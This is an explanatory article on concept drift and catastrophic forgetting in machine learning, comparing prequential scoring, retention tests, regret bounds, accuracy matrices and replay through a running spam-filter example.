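# Concept drift in streaming learning: how models are scored, and how they detect and react to change

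## What drift is and how it differs from forgetting

Concept drift is a change over time in the data that a machine-learning model has to predict. It matters wherever a model stays in use after training, because a rule that fitted last year's data may fit this year's badly. Catastrophic forgetting is a different failure, in which a model loses much of what it had learned when it trains on new material. Both problems arise when data come in over time instead of all at once, but they have separate research communities. The stream learning community concentrates on drift and values quick adaptation, while the continual learning community concentrates on forgetting and values retention.

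A spam filter learns from a data stream, a sequence of examples that arrive in time order. The model usually has to predict each example's label before receiving it. The filter marks each message as spam or legitimate, and the user later supplies the right answer by moving a message into or out of the junk folder. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) describes the work as a loop of predicting, measuring the loss once the true label arrives, and updating the model, though the label may come late or not at all. According to *A Framework for Generating Data to Simulate Changing Environments*, a spam filter's task changes over time because users change their minds about what they want to read and spammers actively look for ways past the filter.

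Researchers disagree about how strictly a stream limits the learner. Cossu, Giannini and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning*, list the usual limits: the learner sees each example once, spends very little time on it, and uses memory that grows more slowly than the stream. Read and Žliobaitė (2022), in *Learning from Data Streams*, had already objected that streaming data do not by themselves impose these limits. After informally surveying contacts in banking, energy and medicine, they complained that many papers treat storing old examples as taboo without asking whether the restriction is realistic.

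### Real and virtual drift

Write x for the features of a message (its words, its sender, its links) and y for its label. The concept at time t is the joint probability distribution that generates messages and labels at that time. It splits into two factors:

P_t(x, y) = P_t(x) P_t(y|x)

P_t(x) is how common each kind of message is at time t, and P_t(y|x) is the probability that a message of that kind is spam. Drift has occurred between two times if the joint distribution P_t(x, y), which is the product of these two, differs between them. Only examples drawn from the distribution can be observed, so any report of drift is an inference from a finite sample.

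Suppose that 10% of a user's messages contain the word "invoice" and that 20% of those are spam. A filter that lets them all through misclassifies 2% of the user's mail, and no other rule based on that word does better. After the user starts a business, 30% of messages contain the word, and 20% of those are still spam. P_t(x) has changed but P_t(y|x) has not. The old rule is still the best one, but its errors have tripled to 6% of all mail. Suppose instead that invoice messages stay at 10% of the mail, but a fraud campaign raises the share of them that are spam to 80%. The old rule now misclassifies 8% of all mail, and the opposite rule, which blocks every invoice message, is better because it would misclassify only 2%.

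The fraud campaign is real drift, in which the correct label for a given input changes. The new business is virtual drift, in which the inputs change but the correct labels for inputs already seen stay the same. Errors rise in both cases, so a rising error rate alone does not show which kind of drift has occurred.

Virtual drift can also require a new model. Cossu and colleagues describe a "zoom-in" drift, in which the data concentrate in a region that previously had few examples, so the model's boundary between classes is only approximate there. This happens when a filter has processed only a handful of Portuguese messages and its owner moves to Lisbon, where such messages become common. If the filter has never processed any Portuguese, they call the drift "expansionary".

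Papers do not use the terms "real drift" and "virtual drift" consistently. Widmer and Kubat's *Effective Learning in Dynamic Environments by Explicit Context Tracking* (1993) used "virtual" for drift that exists only in the computer's model of the world, for instance because the training examples came in a skewed order. Gama and colleagues cite one later author who used it for changes in the data that move the decision boundary, and another who used it for changes that leave the target concept alone. They define it as a change in P(x). By Read and Žliobaitė's wording, a change in P(x|y), the distribution of features within each class, is real drift, so spam with a new vocabulary is real drift. Under Cossu and colleagues' definition, the same spam is virtual drift, provided that every message already seen keeps its label. Two papers that report results on virtual drift may therefore have tested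 different kinds of change. Real drift also has many synonyms, and *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) lists "concept shift", "conditional shift", "permanent drift" and "rigorous concept drifting" among them.

### Abrupt, gradual, incremental and recurring drift

Drifts also differ in how long they take. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) defines a drift's width as the distance between the example where it starts and the example where it ends. Abrupt drift has a width of zero. Gama and colleagues illustrate it with a chemical plant that replaces a sensor with one calibrated differently, which changes the meaning of every later reading.

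In gradual drift, the old and new concepts coexist for a while, and examples come increasingly from the new one. For example, a reader's interest may move from houses to holiday homes, but the reader keeps going back to houses for some weeks. In *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, Widmer and Kubat (1996) modelled this as a steady fall, from 1 to 0, in the probability that the old concept governs the next example. If the transition lasts 200 examples, that probability is 0.75 after the first 50.

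Incremental drift passes through intermediate concepts between the old one and the new one. A sensor that slowly wears out, for example, gets a little less accurate each month rather than switching between two states. According to *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), some researchers treat this as a kind of gradual drift. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) formally separates the two by defining drift as incremental if each step takes the data further from the old concept and nearer to the new one. A probabilistic mixture of two concepts may or may not behave that way. The distinction matters in practice because it affects how models fail partway through the change. Halfway through a mixture, a model of the old concept is still right about many examples and wrong about others. In an incremental drift, models of the old and final concepts may both be somewhat wrong about everything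 at that point.

In recurring drift, an earlier concept returns, as when an old fashion comes back. Seasons are a common but contested example. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) cites them as a case of recurrence, whereas Read and Žliobaitė, who define drift as unforeseeable, count hotter summers and cooler winters as part of the concept. The answer depends largely on the model's features. P(y|x) can stay fixed all year if the date is one of them, but without the date, the same x may call for different predictions in July and January.

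### Catastrophic forgetting

The classic demonstration of catastrophic forgetting used simple addition. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, recounts how McCloskey and Cohen trained a neural network, a system of simple units joined by adjustable numerical weights, on the 17 additions that involve a one, from 1+1 up to 9+1 and 1+9. Once the network had learned these, they trained it on the 17 additions that involve a two. Within one to five rounds of the new training, correct answers on the ones fell from 100% to 20%. After five more rounds they were down to 1%, and by the fifteenth round the network got none of the old sums right. People who learn one list of word pairs and then a conflicting one also forget some of the first list, but gradually.

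French attributes forgetting to the shared weights that make such networks useful. One set of weights holds everything the network has learned, which lets it generalise from one example to another. Training on the first set of sums moves the weights to values that solve them. Training on the next set then changes the same weights, and the procedure doesn't check whether they still solve the first set.

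How complete the forgetting is depends partly on how it is measured. The early studies counted an answer as forgotten unless every output unit came within 0.5 of its original target. Hetherington and Seidenberg instead measured how long a network took to relearn the old material. They found that networks that seemed to have lost everything could often recover it very quickly, though later work found cases of deeper loss.

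### Why neither problem implies the other

Suppose the spam filter stops training for good just before the fraud campaign begins. It still classifies last month's mail exactly as it did then, so it has forgotten nothing. But it lets every fraudulent invoice through, because real drift has changed which messages count as spam while what the filter learned has stayed the same.

A network can forget what it learned even when the correct labels never change. In a standard continual learning exercise, researchers use MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, to train a network first on zeros and ones, then on twos and threes, and so on up to eights and nines. Cossu and colleagues report that if researchers simply continue training on each new pair, accuracy on the earlier digits falls almost to zero because the network predicts only the latest pair.

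But the inputs did change, so the digit sequence contains virtual drift. Lesort, Caccia and Rish (2021), in *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis*, assume that forgetting is always caused by a change in either the data or the learning criterion, the quantity that training optimizes. On that view, forgetting requires a change but not necessarily real drift, and neither real nor virtual drift can make a frozen model forget. Cabrera Martin, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments*, list drift and forgetting as separate challenges. The remedies also differ, since training only on the newest data would fix the frozen filter but made the digit network forget.

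### Two origins

The study of drift goes back to Schlimmer and Granger's *Incremental Learning from Noisy Data* (1986), which illustrated it with a fox that must revise its idea of a rabbit as coats turn brown in summer and lose the brown in winter. They wrote that at each failed prediction the learner has to work out whether it has met noise or the beginning of a change. They tested a program called STAGGER on a toy world of blocks in which the target changed from "small and red" to "green or circular" and then to "medium or large". A decade later, Widmer and Kubat used the same blocks in their work on the FLORA programs, which relied only on a window of recent examples. They attributed drift to hidden context, a circumstance that the learner cannot observe but that changes what its observations mean. Research on forgetting grew out of a different question, whether neural networks were plausible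 models of memory. French credits McCloskey and Cohen's 1989 paper and Ratcliff's 1990 paper with bringing the problem to general attention.

### Learning quickly and keeping what was learned

Both lines of work ran into the stability–plasticity dilemma, the trade-off between keeping what has been learned and learning new things. In FLORA, the size of the window sets the balance. Widmer and Kubat explain that a narrow window holds too few examples to describe the concept reliably, while a wide one slows the reaction to a change because it still contains outdated examples. Schlimmer and Granger found another form of the trade-off in STAGGER, which recovered considerably more slowly after a concept changed when they gave it more than four times as much training on each concept.

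Neural networks store old and new patterns in the same weights, so learning new patterns can make them forget old ones. French reviews several methods that reduce this forgetting by making the internal representations sparse, so that each input activates only a few units and new patterns overlap less with old ones. These methods also make the network worse at generalising to new examples and at telling inputs apart.

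Stability means somewhat different things in the two settings, and a learner can be very stable in one sense but not at all in the other. For a program with a window, it mainly means resisting noise, so that a single mislabelled message doesn't overturn a good rule. For the digit network, it means remembering material that may not appear again for a long time, or ever.

### What the two fields dispute

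Schlimmer and Granger considered a fox that meets all the white rabbits first and all the brown ones afterwards. They argued that describing prey as white and then changing the description to brown suits this situation better than a rule that covers "white or brown". McCloskey and Cohen's network was also trained on one kind of material and then another, but it was meant to retain the first kind, and the problem was that it lost it.

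Researchers therefore disagree about what to score. Stream learning mostly uses prequential evaluation, which scores each prediction before the model trains on that example, so forgetting something that no longer appears in the stream doesn't lower the score. Continual learning mostly uses retention evaluation, which tests the current model on held-out data from earlier concepts or tasks. The frozen spam filter does well on a retention test because it still classifies old mail as accurately as before, but it scores badly in prequential evaluation because it does badly on new messages. A network that has just learned eights and nines has the opposite result, since it does well on the current digits but fails on zero through seven.

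The other dispute is about how a model should respond to change. It can react only when a drift detector, an algorithm that monitors the errors or the inputs, raises an alarm. It can adapt with every example without checking whether drift has occurred. Or it can keep several models and change how much it relies on each as the data change. Read and Žliobaitė think the field has overemphasized accurate detection, even in work that aims to classify the next example correctly.

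## The case for scoring each prediction as it is made

A spam filter in use is valuable only for mail that has yet to arrive, so stream-learning researchers treat its record on new messages as the natural measure of its performance. In the lecture slides *Learning from Data Streams versus (Online) Continual Learning*, Pfahringer says stream learning aims to "quickly adjust to the current concept only".

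### Predict, score, then train

The method comes from statistics, where Dawid (1984) set out the prequential approach in *Present Position and Potential Developments*. Dawid's later tutorial, *Prequential Analysis*, explains the word as a contraction of "predictive sequential". The central rule is that no observation may contribute to its own forecast. A model tested on an example it has already trained on may reproduce the answer and look better than it is.

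In a data stream, the evaluator repeats five steps for every example:

1. The model receives the input x_t.
2. It predicts a label.
3. The true label y_t arrives.
4. The evaluator records the loss e_t, which in classification is usually 0 for a hit and 1 for a miss.
5. The model trains on the pair (x_t, y_t).

Read and Žliobaitė point out that scoring each prediction as it is made involves two streams, one of inputs to predict and one of labelled pairs to learn from. The second must run at least one step behind the first, or the labels would already be known and there would be nothing to predict. The score is harder to interpret when labels arrive after long delays or tend to repeat from one example to the next.

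The usual alternatives to prequential evaluation suit streams poorly. Haug, Tramountani and Kasneci (2022) object in *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams* that a single split into training and test data evaluates only one stage of a model that keeps changing. A periodic holdout test, which applies the current model to a separate test set at intervals, is better but can miss a concept that appears and disappears between tests. The test set also has to represent the current concept, so someone has to keep updating it. Haug and colleagues would use periodic holdout only when both the data and the model are known to be stable. Prequential evaluation needs no separate test set because it tests the model on each labelled example before training on it.

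A shared protocol would also make results easier to compare. Haug and colleagues collected the accuracies reported in five papers for the same basic Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows from a stream and splits a node once enough examples support the split. On one dataset, Covertype, accuracy ranged from 66.8% to 80.3%. The researchers attribute the spread to differences in evaluation strategy and to details missing from the papers.

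### Three ways to average the losses

Even with the five steps fixed, the evaluator still has to turn a long list of hits and misses into a number. Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues (2012), in *On evaluating stream learning algorithms*, compare three ways of doing so. The running average gives every loss since the start the same weight:

P(i) = (e_1 + e_2 + … + e_i) / i

The sliding window averages only the last w losses:

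P_w(i) = (e_(i−w+1) + … + e_i) / w

The fading factor α, a number slightly below 1, shrinks the weight of every old loss a little at each step. The evaluator keeps a weighted sum of losses S and a matching sum of weights N, both starting from zero, and divides one by the other:

S(i) = e_i + α S(i−1)
N(i) = 1 + α N(i−1)
P_α(i) = S(i) / N(i)

N approaches 1/(1−α), which works as a rough equivalent of the window's width.

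Suppose a new spam filter classifies 16 messages, and a fraud campaign begins after the tenth. The filter gets the first two messages wrong while it is still learning, the next eight right, the first three of the campaign wrong and the last three right. The window size is 4 and the fading factor α is 0.75, for which 1/(1−α) is also 4. At message 13 the filter has made five errors, so the running average is 5/13, or 38%. The last four losses are 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the window average is 75%. For the fading factor, S was 1.85 and N was 3.87 after message 12. S becomes 1 + 0.75 × 1.85 = 2.39 and N becomes 1 + 0.75 × 3.87 = 3.90, so the estimate S/N is 61%.

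| Message | Loss | Running average | Window of 4 | Fading factor 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 20% | 0% | 5% |
| 11 | 1 | 27% | 25% | 30% |
| 12 | 1 | 33% | 50% | 48% |
| 13 | 1 | 38% | 75% | 61% |
| 14 | 0 | 36% | 75% | 46% |
| 15 | 0 | 33% | 50% | 34% |
| 16 | 0 | 31% | 25% | 25% |

Just before the campaign, the running average is still 20%, although the filter has been right eight times in a row. Gama and colleagues call this estimate pessimistic because it includes errors made by a much less experienced version of the model. The running average also reacts weakly to the change. The window reacts strongly but discards old losses abruptly. When the filter is right again at message 14, the fading estimate falls at once, but the window stays at 75% because the prediction that drops out of it was also correct.

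Gama and colleagues prove that, on a stream without drift, the choice between a running average, a window estimate and a fading estimate hardly matters in the long run. If the learner is consistent, meaning that with enough examples its error rate gets arbitrarily close to the lowest any classifier could reach, the running average converges to that lowest rate. The window estimate also converges to it if the window is large enough, and the fading estimate does so approximately.

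The proofs don't cover drift, so the researchers tested that case by experiment. They generated four streams with one abrupt change each, trained two versions of the Hoeffding tree on them, and fed each error estimate to a standard drift detector, the Page–Hinkley test. With the running average, the detector missed the change in seven of the eight combinations of stream and learner. In the eighth, it needed an average of 19,698 examples after the change to detect it, compared with 836 with a fading factor of 0.997. With windows and fading factors, the detector found the change in every combination, though in one of them it missed it in one or two of the ten runs.

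Both remedies, the window and the fading factor, require the evaluator to pick a setting. When the true error rate is near 50%, a window of 1,000 examples estimates it to within about 3 percentage points with 95% confidence, and a window of 10,000 to within about 1 point. But a wider window is slower to show a change. With a fading factor, the evaluator stores only two numbers instead of a whole window of losses. When Gama and colleagues tested whether two classifiers differed significantly on a drifting stream, the answer depended on the fading factor. A prequential score is therefore hard to interpret without its window size or fading factor.

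The plain running average is still the right figure for measuring how many errors the filter has made since the beginning. The other two estimate how well the filter is doing now.

### Why the score requires no memorisation

Write f_t for the model as it stands at time t, after training on the examples before t. Over T steps, the prequential total is

L(y_1, f_1(x_1)) + L(y_2, f_2(x_2)) + … + L(y_T, f_T(x_T))

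where L is the loss. Every term pairs the model held at one time with the data from that same time. The term L(y_1, f_T(x_1)), which would test the final model on the first example, isn't in the sum. Suppose that after message 16 someone had tested the spam filter again on the first ten messages and it had got all of them wrong. Every number in the table would be the same. Continual learning researchers fill in a matrix of accuracies, with each stage of training tested on each task, precisely to obtain the missing terms.

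Stream-learning researchers make this omission deliberately. As Cossu and colleagues describe the field's position, the system discards its knowledge of past concepts and relearns it from scratch if needed. After a real drift, the old knowledge is also wrong, as it was for the frozen filter during the fraud campaign. Even when old knowledge stays correct, keeping it takes memory and training time that the learner could use for the current concept. *Streaming Continual Learning for Unified Adaptive Intelligence in Dynamic Environments* (2026), which proposes merging the two fields, accepts this argument for concepts that will not reappear and recommends prequential evaluation for measuring adaptation. It also recommends separate test sets for selected concepts that the user still cares about.

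The prequential score also depends on fewer decisions by the evaluator. For a retention test, the evaluator must divide the past into concepts, set aside test data from each, and decide how much each should count. In many natural streams, nobody knows where one concept ended and the next began. Prequential evaluation weights each kind of example by how often it occurs in the stream, so a kind of message that makes up 30% of the mail contributes 30% of the scored predictions.

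### When remembering improves the score

Storing old rules improves this score if it improves later predictions. Suppose the fraud campaign comes and goes, and each time it returns, a filter that discarded the old rule makes 20 more errors while relearning it than a filter that kept it. If the campaign returns five times in 10,000 messages, the first filter makes 100 extra errors, and its running average is one percentage point worse. If the campaign never returns, the difference is zero. The first filter may even score better if storing old rules makes the second slower to react to other changes.

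What a model learned earlier is most clearly useful when an old concept recurs, but it can also help with a new one. Cossu and colleagues note that a mild drift may leave large parts of the input space unaffected, so a learner that discards everything it has learned at each alarm has to relearn rules that were still correct. The extra errors it makes while relearning count toward its prequential score.

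However, remembering an old pattern improves a model's prequential score only if the pattern recurs before the recorded stream ends. If the campaign returns a week after the last scored message, being able to recognise it does not improve the score. Prequential evaluation is probably still good enough for a shopping recommender, but it may not be for a rare and expensive kind of fraud, because the test stream might contain one episode or none.

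### Comparing the learner with a moving target

A prequential total is hard to judge by itself, since some streams are too noisy for any model to do well. Researchers in online learning theory therefore subtract the loss of a comparator and study the difference, called regret. Let f_t(w) now stand for the loss that a model w would incur at step t, and let w_t be the model the learner actually used. Static regret compares the learner with the best single model, chosen in hindsight:

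f_1(w_1) + … + f_T(w_T) − min over w of [f_1(w) + … + f_T(w)]

Dynamic regret compares it with a sequence of models u_1, …, u_T, which may change at every step:

f_1(w_1) + … + f_T(w_T) − [f_1(u_1) + … + f_T(u_T)]

Static and dynamic regret differ in the fraud campaign example. A filter that lets every invoice through makes 20 errors in the 1,000 messages before the campaign begins and 80 in the 1,000 after. A filter that blocks every invoice makes 80 and then 20. Either fixed rule makes 100 errors in total, while a comparator that switches from the first rule to the second when the campaign begins makes 40. A frozen filter that always lets invoices through therefore has a static regret of 0, because it matches the best fixed rule, but a dynamic regret of 60. A filter that switches a little late and makes 55 errors has a static regret of −45 and a dynamic regret of 15.

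The comparator's freedom to change must be limited. If it could change its rule at every message, it could block exactly those invoices that turn out to be spam and make no errors, a standard no learner could meet. Zhang, Lu and Zhou (2018), in *Adaptive Online Learning in Dynamic Environments*, object to comparing the learner with the best model for each separate step, because on a stationary but noisy stream that model fits the noise. According to *Dynamic Regret of Strongly Adaptive Methods* (2017), dynamic regret in the worst case grows at least as fast as the number of steps unless there is a limit on how much the comparators or the losses change. Every useful bound therefore includes a measure of change.

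Total variation is one such measure. In *Online Forecasting of Total-Variation-bounded Sequences* (2019), a forecaster predicts n hidden values one at a time and observes each value only afterwards, with independent noise of scale σ. The sum of the absolute changes from one hidden value to the next is at most C_n. An algorithm called ARROWS then keeps its cumulative squared error to the order of

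n^(1/3) C_n^(2/3) σ^(4/3)

up to logarithmic factors, plus terms that don't grow with n as long as C_n stays fixed. With C_n and σ both equal to 1, this leading term is 10 after 1,000 steps and 100 after a million, so the average error per step falls from 0.01 to 0.0001. If C_n grows in proportion to n, the leading term does too, and the guarantee no longer promises any improvement. The paper also proves a lower bound that matches up to a logarithmic factor, and shows that no linear forecaster can achieve the optimal rate. A moving average with fixed weights is a linear forecaster, so a window whose width never changes is not the best possible response to this kind of drift.

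For general convex losses, Zhang and colleagues measure change by the path length P_T, the total distance the comparator moves. If the gradients and the set of allowed models are bounded, their method keeps dynamic regret to the order of √(T(1 + P_T)), and they prove that no method can improve on that order. The method runs several copies of gradient descent with different step sizes and gives more weight to those that have predicted well, so it doesn't need P_T in advance.

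Losses with more curvature allow faster tracking. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Dimension-Optimal Dynamic Regret in Exp-Concave Online Learning*, proved a bound for exp-concave losses, a class that includes squared and logistic loss on bounded predictions. An automated research system running on GPT-5.6 Sol did nearly all of the work. For a model with d parameters, and again without knowing P_T, the bound is of the order of

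d + d^(1/3) T^(1/3) P_T^(2/3)

up to logarithmic factors, provided the path isn't too long relative to T. They also proved that no learner can do better than this, up to logarithms, once T is at least of the order of d². For a million steps, eight parameters and a path length of 1, the formula gives about 200, where the general convex one gives about 1,400. Constants are left out of both figures.

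These theorems support the stream-learning position by showing that a learner can adapt quickly without having to retain the past. However, they apply to losses that are convex in the model's parameters, so they don't directly cover neural networks or decision trees. The bounds also don't improve when old rules recur. A comparator that alternates between two rules accumulates as much path length as one that moves the same distance to a new rule each time, so both get the same bound, even though a learner with a memory could do much better in the first case. Zhang and colleagues describe a variant of path length, by Hall and Willett, that counts only departures from a predicted path, so a return to an old rule adds nothing if the learner's model of change predicts it.

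### An average over the stream in which forgetting costs something

Averaging over a whole stream does not in itself make forgetting free. That depends on which data each successive model has to handle. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, studied agents built on a language model whose weights stay frozen. These agents adapt by rewriting their harness, which is everything around the model: its prompt, stored memories, skill files and control code. The study's objective is an average over time,

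(1/T) [J(π_1) + J(π_2) + … + J(π_T)]

where π_t is the agent after t updates. But J(π) is the agent's expected reward averaged over all K families of tasks in the stream, including those that are not currently supplying any tasks. If an agent loses 10 points on one of four families halfway through, J drops by 2.5 points for the whole second half, which takes 1.25 points off the average for the stream. In prequential evaluation the same loss costs nothing unless tasks from that family arrive again.

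Testing every version of an agent on everything would be expensive, so Chen and colleagues tested after every 50 tasks, on held-out tasks from every family. All the agents used Gemini 3.6 Flash. In one stream, the agent first met 50 requests that lacked details it had to ask the user for, and then 50 complete requests, where needless questions counted against it. GEPA, a method that rewrites a shared section of the prompt, gained 15.5 points on the first family during that family's block. By the end of the second block, it had gained 6.5 points on the second family but kept only 2.5 points of its gain on the first. The agent now asked for clarification on 11.2% of incomplete requests, down from 29.8%.

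A prequential score for this stream would not reflect the 13-point loss, because no incomplete request arrived after the fiftieth task. The study's average does include the loss. Losing 13 points on one of the two families at one of the two checkpoints lowers the average gain by 3.25 points, and GEPA's reported average gain was 6.4 points. The loss was avoidable, since an agent could follow both rules by asking only when a detail is missing.

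Prequential scores do reflect damage to the tasks that come next. In another stream, training on simulated science experiments lowered GEPA's accuracy on the complete requests by 5.5 points just before the stream switched to them. The agent would have started the new block with that lower accuracy, and its next-step score included the effect. Across the four streams, GEPA gained the most within each block, 6.2 points on average, and also lost the most outside it, 4.3 points. ReasoningBank, which stores memories of past tasks and retrieves the most similar one, gained 3.3 points and lost 1.9. The streams had only 100 to 200 tasks each and the study used a single base model, so the effects may differ in size for other agents.

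Prequential evaluation puts all the weight on the family currently supplying tasks, while the study's objective weights every family equally at every step. If the stream draws each task from a family chosen uniformly at random, the expected reward on the next task is exactly J(π_t), and the two scores agree. Chen and colleagues ran such a mixed stream as a control, with four families and 200 tasks. GEPA's final gain was 0.9 points, compared with 5.8 when the same families arrived in blocks, so rules for different tasks interfered with one another in the shared prompt even when every family kept appearing.

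## The case for testing a model on everything it has learned

Prequential evaluation scores a model on whatever the stream supplies next, but the model's users may need it for something else. Suppose an email provider has archives of mail in English, Portuguese and Polish that are together too large to handle at once. It trains a neural spam filter on one archive after another, then installs a frozen copy for every customer. The Polish archive came last only by chance. Most customers may write in English, and what the filter learned about English spam is still correct.

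Cossu and colleagues call this an artificial stream. In a natural stream, such as sensor readings, data arrive as the world produces them, and data from the last hour often help predict the next. In an artificial stream, the order depends on how someone reads the data, so it doesn't help predict later queries. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, therefore ask for a model that can answer a query about a past, current or future task at any time.

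The stream-learning answer, relearning an old concept when it returns, works only if labels keep arriving, and a frozen filter gets none. Lesort and colleagues divide the two scores along these lines. A score accumulated during learning suits a model that keeps learning while in use, and a score for the final model suits one that is deployed frozen or needs outside validation before release. The second score is

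E_1[L(y, f_T(x))] + E_2[L(y, f_T(x))] + … + E_T[L(y, f_T(x))]

where E_t is the average over examples from concept t. Unlike in the prequential total, the final model f_T appears in every term.

Retaining what a model has learned would also save money. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) reports that companies tend to retrain networks periodically from scratch on all their data, despite the large computing cost, because continuing to train an existing network often gives disappointing results, even when old and new data are used together.

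### The accuracy matrix

Retention evaluation starts with a table. After the model finishes each task, the evaluator tests it on held-out data from every task and writes R(i, j) for its accuracy on task j after training on task i. The filter's matrix might look like this:

| After training on | English | Portuguese | Polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 60% | 55% |
| Portuguese | 94% | 88% | 58% |
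| Polish | 70% | 78% | 92% |

Average accuracy is the mean of the last row:

[R(T, 1) + … + R(T, T)] / T = (70 + 78 + 92) / 3 = 80%

Backward transfer compares each earlier task's final score with its score just after its own training, and averages over the first T − 1 tasks:

[(70 − 90) + (78 − 88)] / 2 = −15 points

Forgetting, as *From Generic to Dedicated* (2026) defines it, measures the fall from the best score the model ever had on the task:

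[(94 − 70) + (88 − 78)] / 2 = 17 points

The last two figures differ because training on Portuguese first raised the English score from 90% to 94%. Forgetting in this sense is never negative, because the best score can be the final one, so only backward transfer can show that later training improved an old task. Cossu and colleagues define forgetting as backward transfer with the sign reversed, so readers comparing papers have to check which definition each uses. The entries above the diagonal are scores on languages the filter has not yet trained on. Researchers use them to measure forward transfer, which is how much earlier tasks help with later ones.

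The mean of the diagonal is called learning accuracy, and here it is 90%. It is tied to the other measures by an identity, because the last task contributes nothing to the difference between the last row and the diagonal:

average accuracy = learning accuracy + (T − 1)/T × backward transfer

For the filter, this gives 90 − (2/3) × 15 = 80. Average accuracy therefore combines how well a model learns with how well it remembers. Van de Ven and colleagues give an example of two models trained on two tasks. One ends with 0% on the first task and 100% on the second. The other is completely rigid and ends with 100% on the first and 0% on the second. Both average 50%. Backward transfer distinguishes them, but it gives the rigid model a score of zero, which indicates no forgetting, even though that model learned nothing new. Backward transfer therefore needs to be reported with learning accuracy.

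In Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's experiments, extra training raised a network's average accuracy straight after each task but lowered its average accuracy on all tasks at the end. They trained a small network on 20 tasks of 1,000 handwritten digits each, with the digits in each task rotated by a different angle. With one pass over each task's data, final average accuracy was 53% and backward transfer was −8 points. With five passes, final average accuracy fell to 43% and backward transfer to −40 points. These figures imply that average accuracy straight after each task rose from about 61% to 81%.

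By convention, average accuracy also gives every task the same weight. If 80% of the customers' mail is in English and 10% in each of the other languages, the final filter classifies 73% of it correctly, though its average accuracy is 80%. An evaluator who knows how often each kind of query will occur can weight the columns accordingly, but these frequencies are often unknown.

The test data must also stay out of training. *The CLEAR Benchmark* (2022) includes a streaming protocol in which each period's test set later becomes training data. Under that protocol, it reports forward transfer and accuracy on the next period but not backward transfer, because the model has already trained on the old test images.

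### Three settings, mostly without real drift

Continual learning researchers distinguish three settings by what information the model receives at test time and what it must predict. Suppose a network learns the ten digits one pair at a time and is then tested on an image of a 3. In the task-incremental setting, the network also receives the pair as input, so it only has to choose between 2 and 3. In the domain-incremental setting, it has to classify the digit as even or odd without that information. In the class-incremental setting, it has to choose among all ten digits.

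A task-incremental learner could keep a separate network for each pair of digits and never forget anything. Van de Ven and colleagues therefore see the challenge there as using what the tasks have in common to outperform separate networks. Class-incremental learning is much harder because the network must tell a 1 from a 7 even though the two never appeared in the same stage of training.

In all three settings the drift is virtual, because an image of a 3 is always a 3 and always odd. *Beyond Supervised Continual Learning* (2022) distinguishes two forms of virtual drift: new data with new labels in class-incremental streams, and new data with familiar labels in domain-incremental streams. *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) specifies that each class in the domain-incremental setting means the same thing in every task. Real drift is unlikely in these tests because researchers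 usually build them by dividing up an existing labelled dataset, which doesn't change the labels.

As an exception, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato allow the same input to need different answers in two tasks, but they supply a descriptor with each input that identifies the task. If the descriptor counts as part of the input, the right answer to a given input never changes. Their rotated digits contain a little real drift when the network ignores the descriptor, because an upside-down 6 looks like a 9 but keeps the label 6.

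Stable labels are what make a retention test fair. An old test set measures memory only as long as its answers are still right.

### Anytime accuracy

A matrix with one row per task records the model's accuracy only at the end of each task. Suppose the filter's accuracy on English mail drops to 40% in the first few batches of Polish mail, then climbs back to 70% by the end of that task. The matrix would contain only the 70%, though a customer filtering English mail during the drop would have had much lower accuracy.

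Online continual learning is a branch of the field in which data arrive in small batches and the model usually goes through them only once. Its researchers often test far more frequently. *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation on Online Continual Learning* (2023) evaluates the model after every batch. *New Insights on Reducing Abrupt Representation Change in Online Continual Learning* (2022) defines anytime accuracy at time k as the average accuracy on the test sets of all distributions seen so far. Averaging it over the stream gives

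[A(1) + A(2) + … + A(n)] / n

where A(k) is the anytime accuracy after batch k. With the three rows of the filter's matrix as the only checkpoints, the values are 90%, 91% and 80%, and their average is 87%.

One reason for this measure is that a test at the end can reward a method that has no usable model before then. GDumb, for example, collects a class-balanced sample from the stream and trains on it only when the task is over, according to *Survey on Online Streaming Continual Learning* (Gunasekara, Pfahringer and colleagues, 2023).

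Anytime accuracy is a step towards prequential evaluation because it scores the model throughout the stream. But while Polish mail is arriving, two-thirds of the score still comes from English and Portuguese, whereas a prequential score would count only Polish at that point. The average also gives more weight to earlier languages. English makes up all of the score at the first checkpoint, half at the second and a third at the last, so it accounts for 61% of the average, while Polish accounts for 11%. A method that preserves accuracy on the first language especially well can therefore look better than it would under equal weights.

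An average can still miss a large but brief drop in accuracy. *Layerwise Proximal Replay* (2024) also reports worst-case accuracy, which averages the current task's accuracy with the lowest accuracy on each earlier task since training on that task ended. If the filter's accuracy fell as low as 40% on English and 60% on Portuguese, and is 92% on the current task, its worst-case accuracy is (40 + 60 + 92) / 3 = 64%, compared with a final average of 80%.

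### Replay and weight regularisation

Bidaki, Mohammadkhah and colleagues (2025), in *Online Continual Learning*, reviewed 81 methods and sorted them into three groups: replay, regularisation and changes to the network's architecture. Replay mixes stored old examples into current training. With θ for the network's weights and η for the step size, each update is

θ ← θ − η [∇L(new batch) + ∇L(batch from memory)]

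The second gradient estimates how to reduce the loss on old tasks, so the update works directly towards high average accuracy. The memory is usually small, so the choice of examples matters. Gunasekara and colleagues describe reservoir sampling, a common scheme that gives every example in the stream the same chance of being in memory. If the memory has M places, the nth example enters with probability M/n and replaces a stored one at random. Replay requires extra computation at every step, but van de Ven and colleagues note that a fairly small amount of replay can be enough, because learning something is usually harder than retaining it.

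Weight regularisation stores no examples. It records the weights θ* at the end of the old task, with an estimate F_k of how much that task depends on each weight k, and then penalises changes to the important ones. For a quadratic penalty, the update is

θ_k ← θ_k − η [∂L/∂θ_k + λ F_k (θ_k − θ*_k)]

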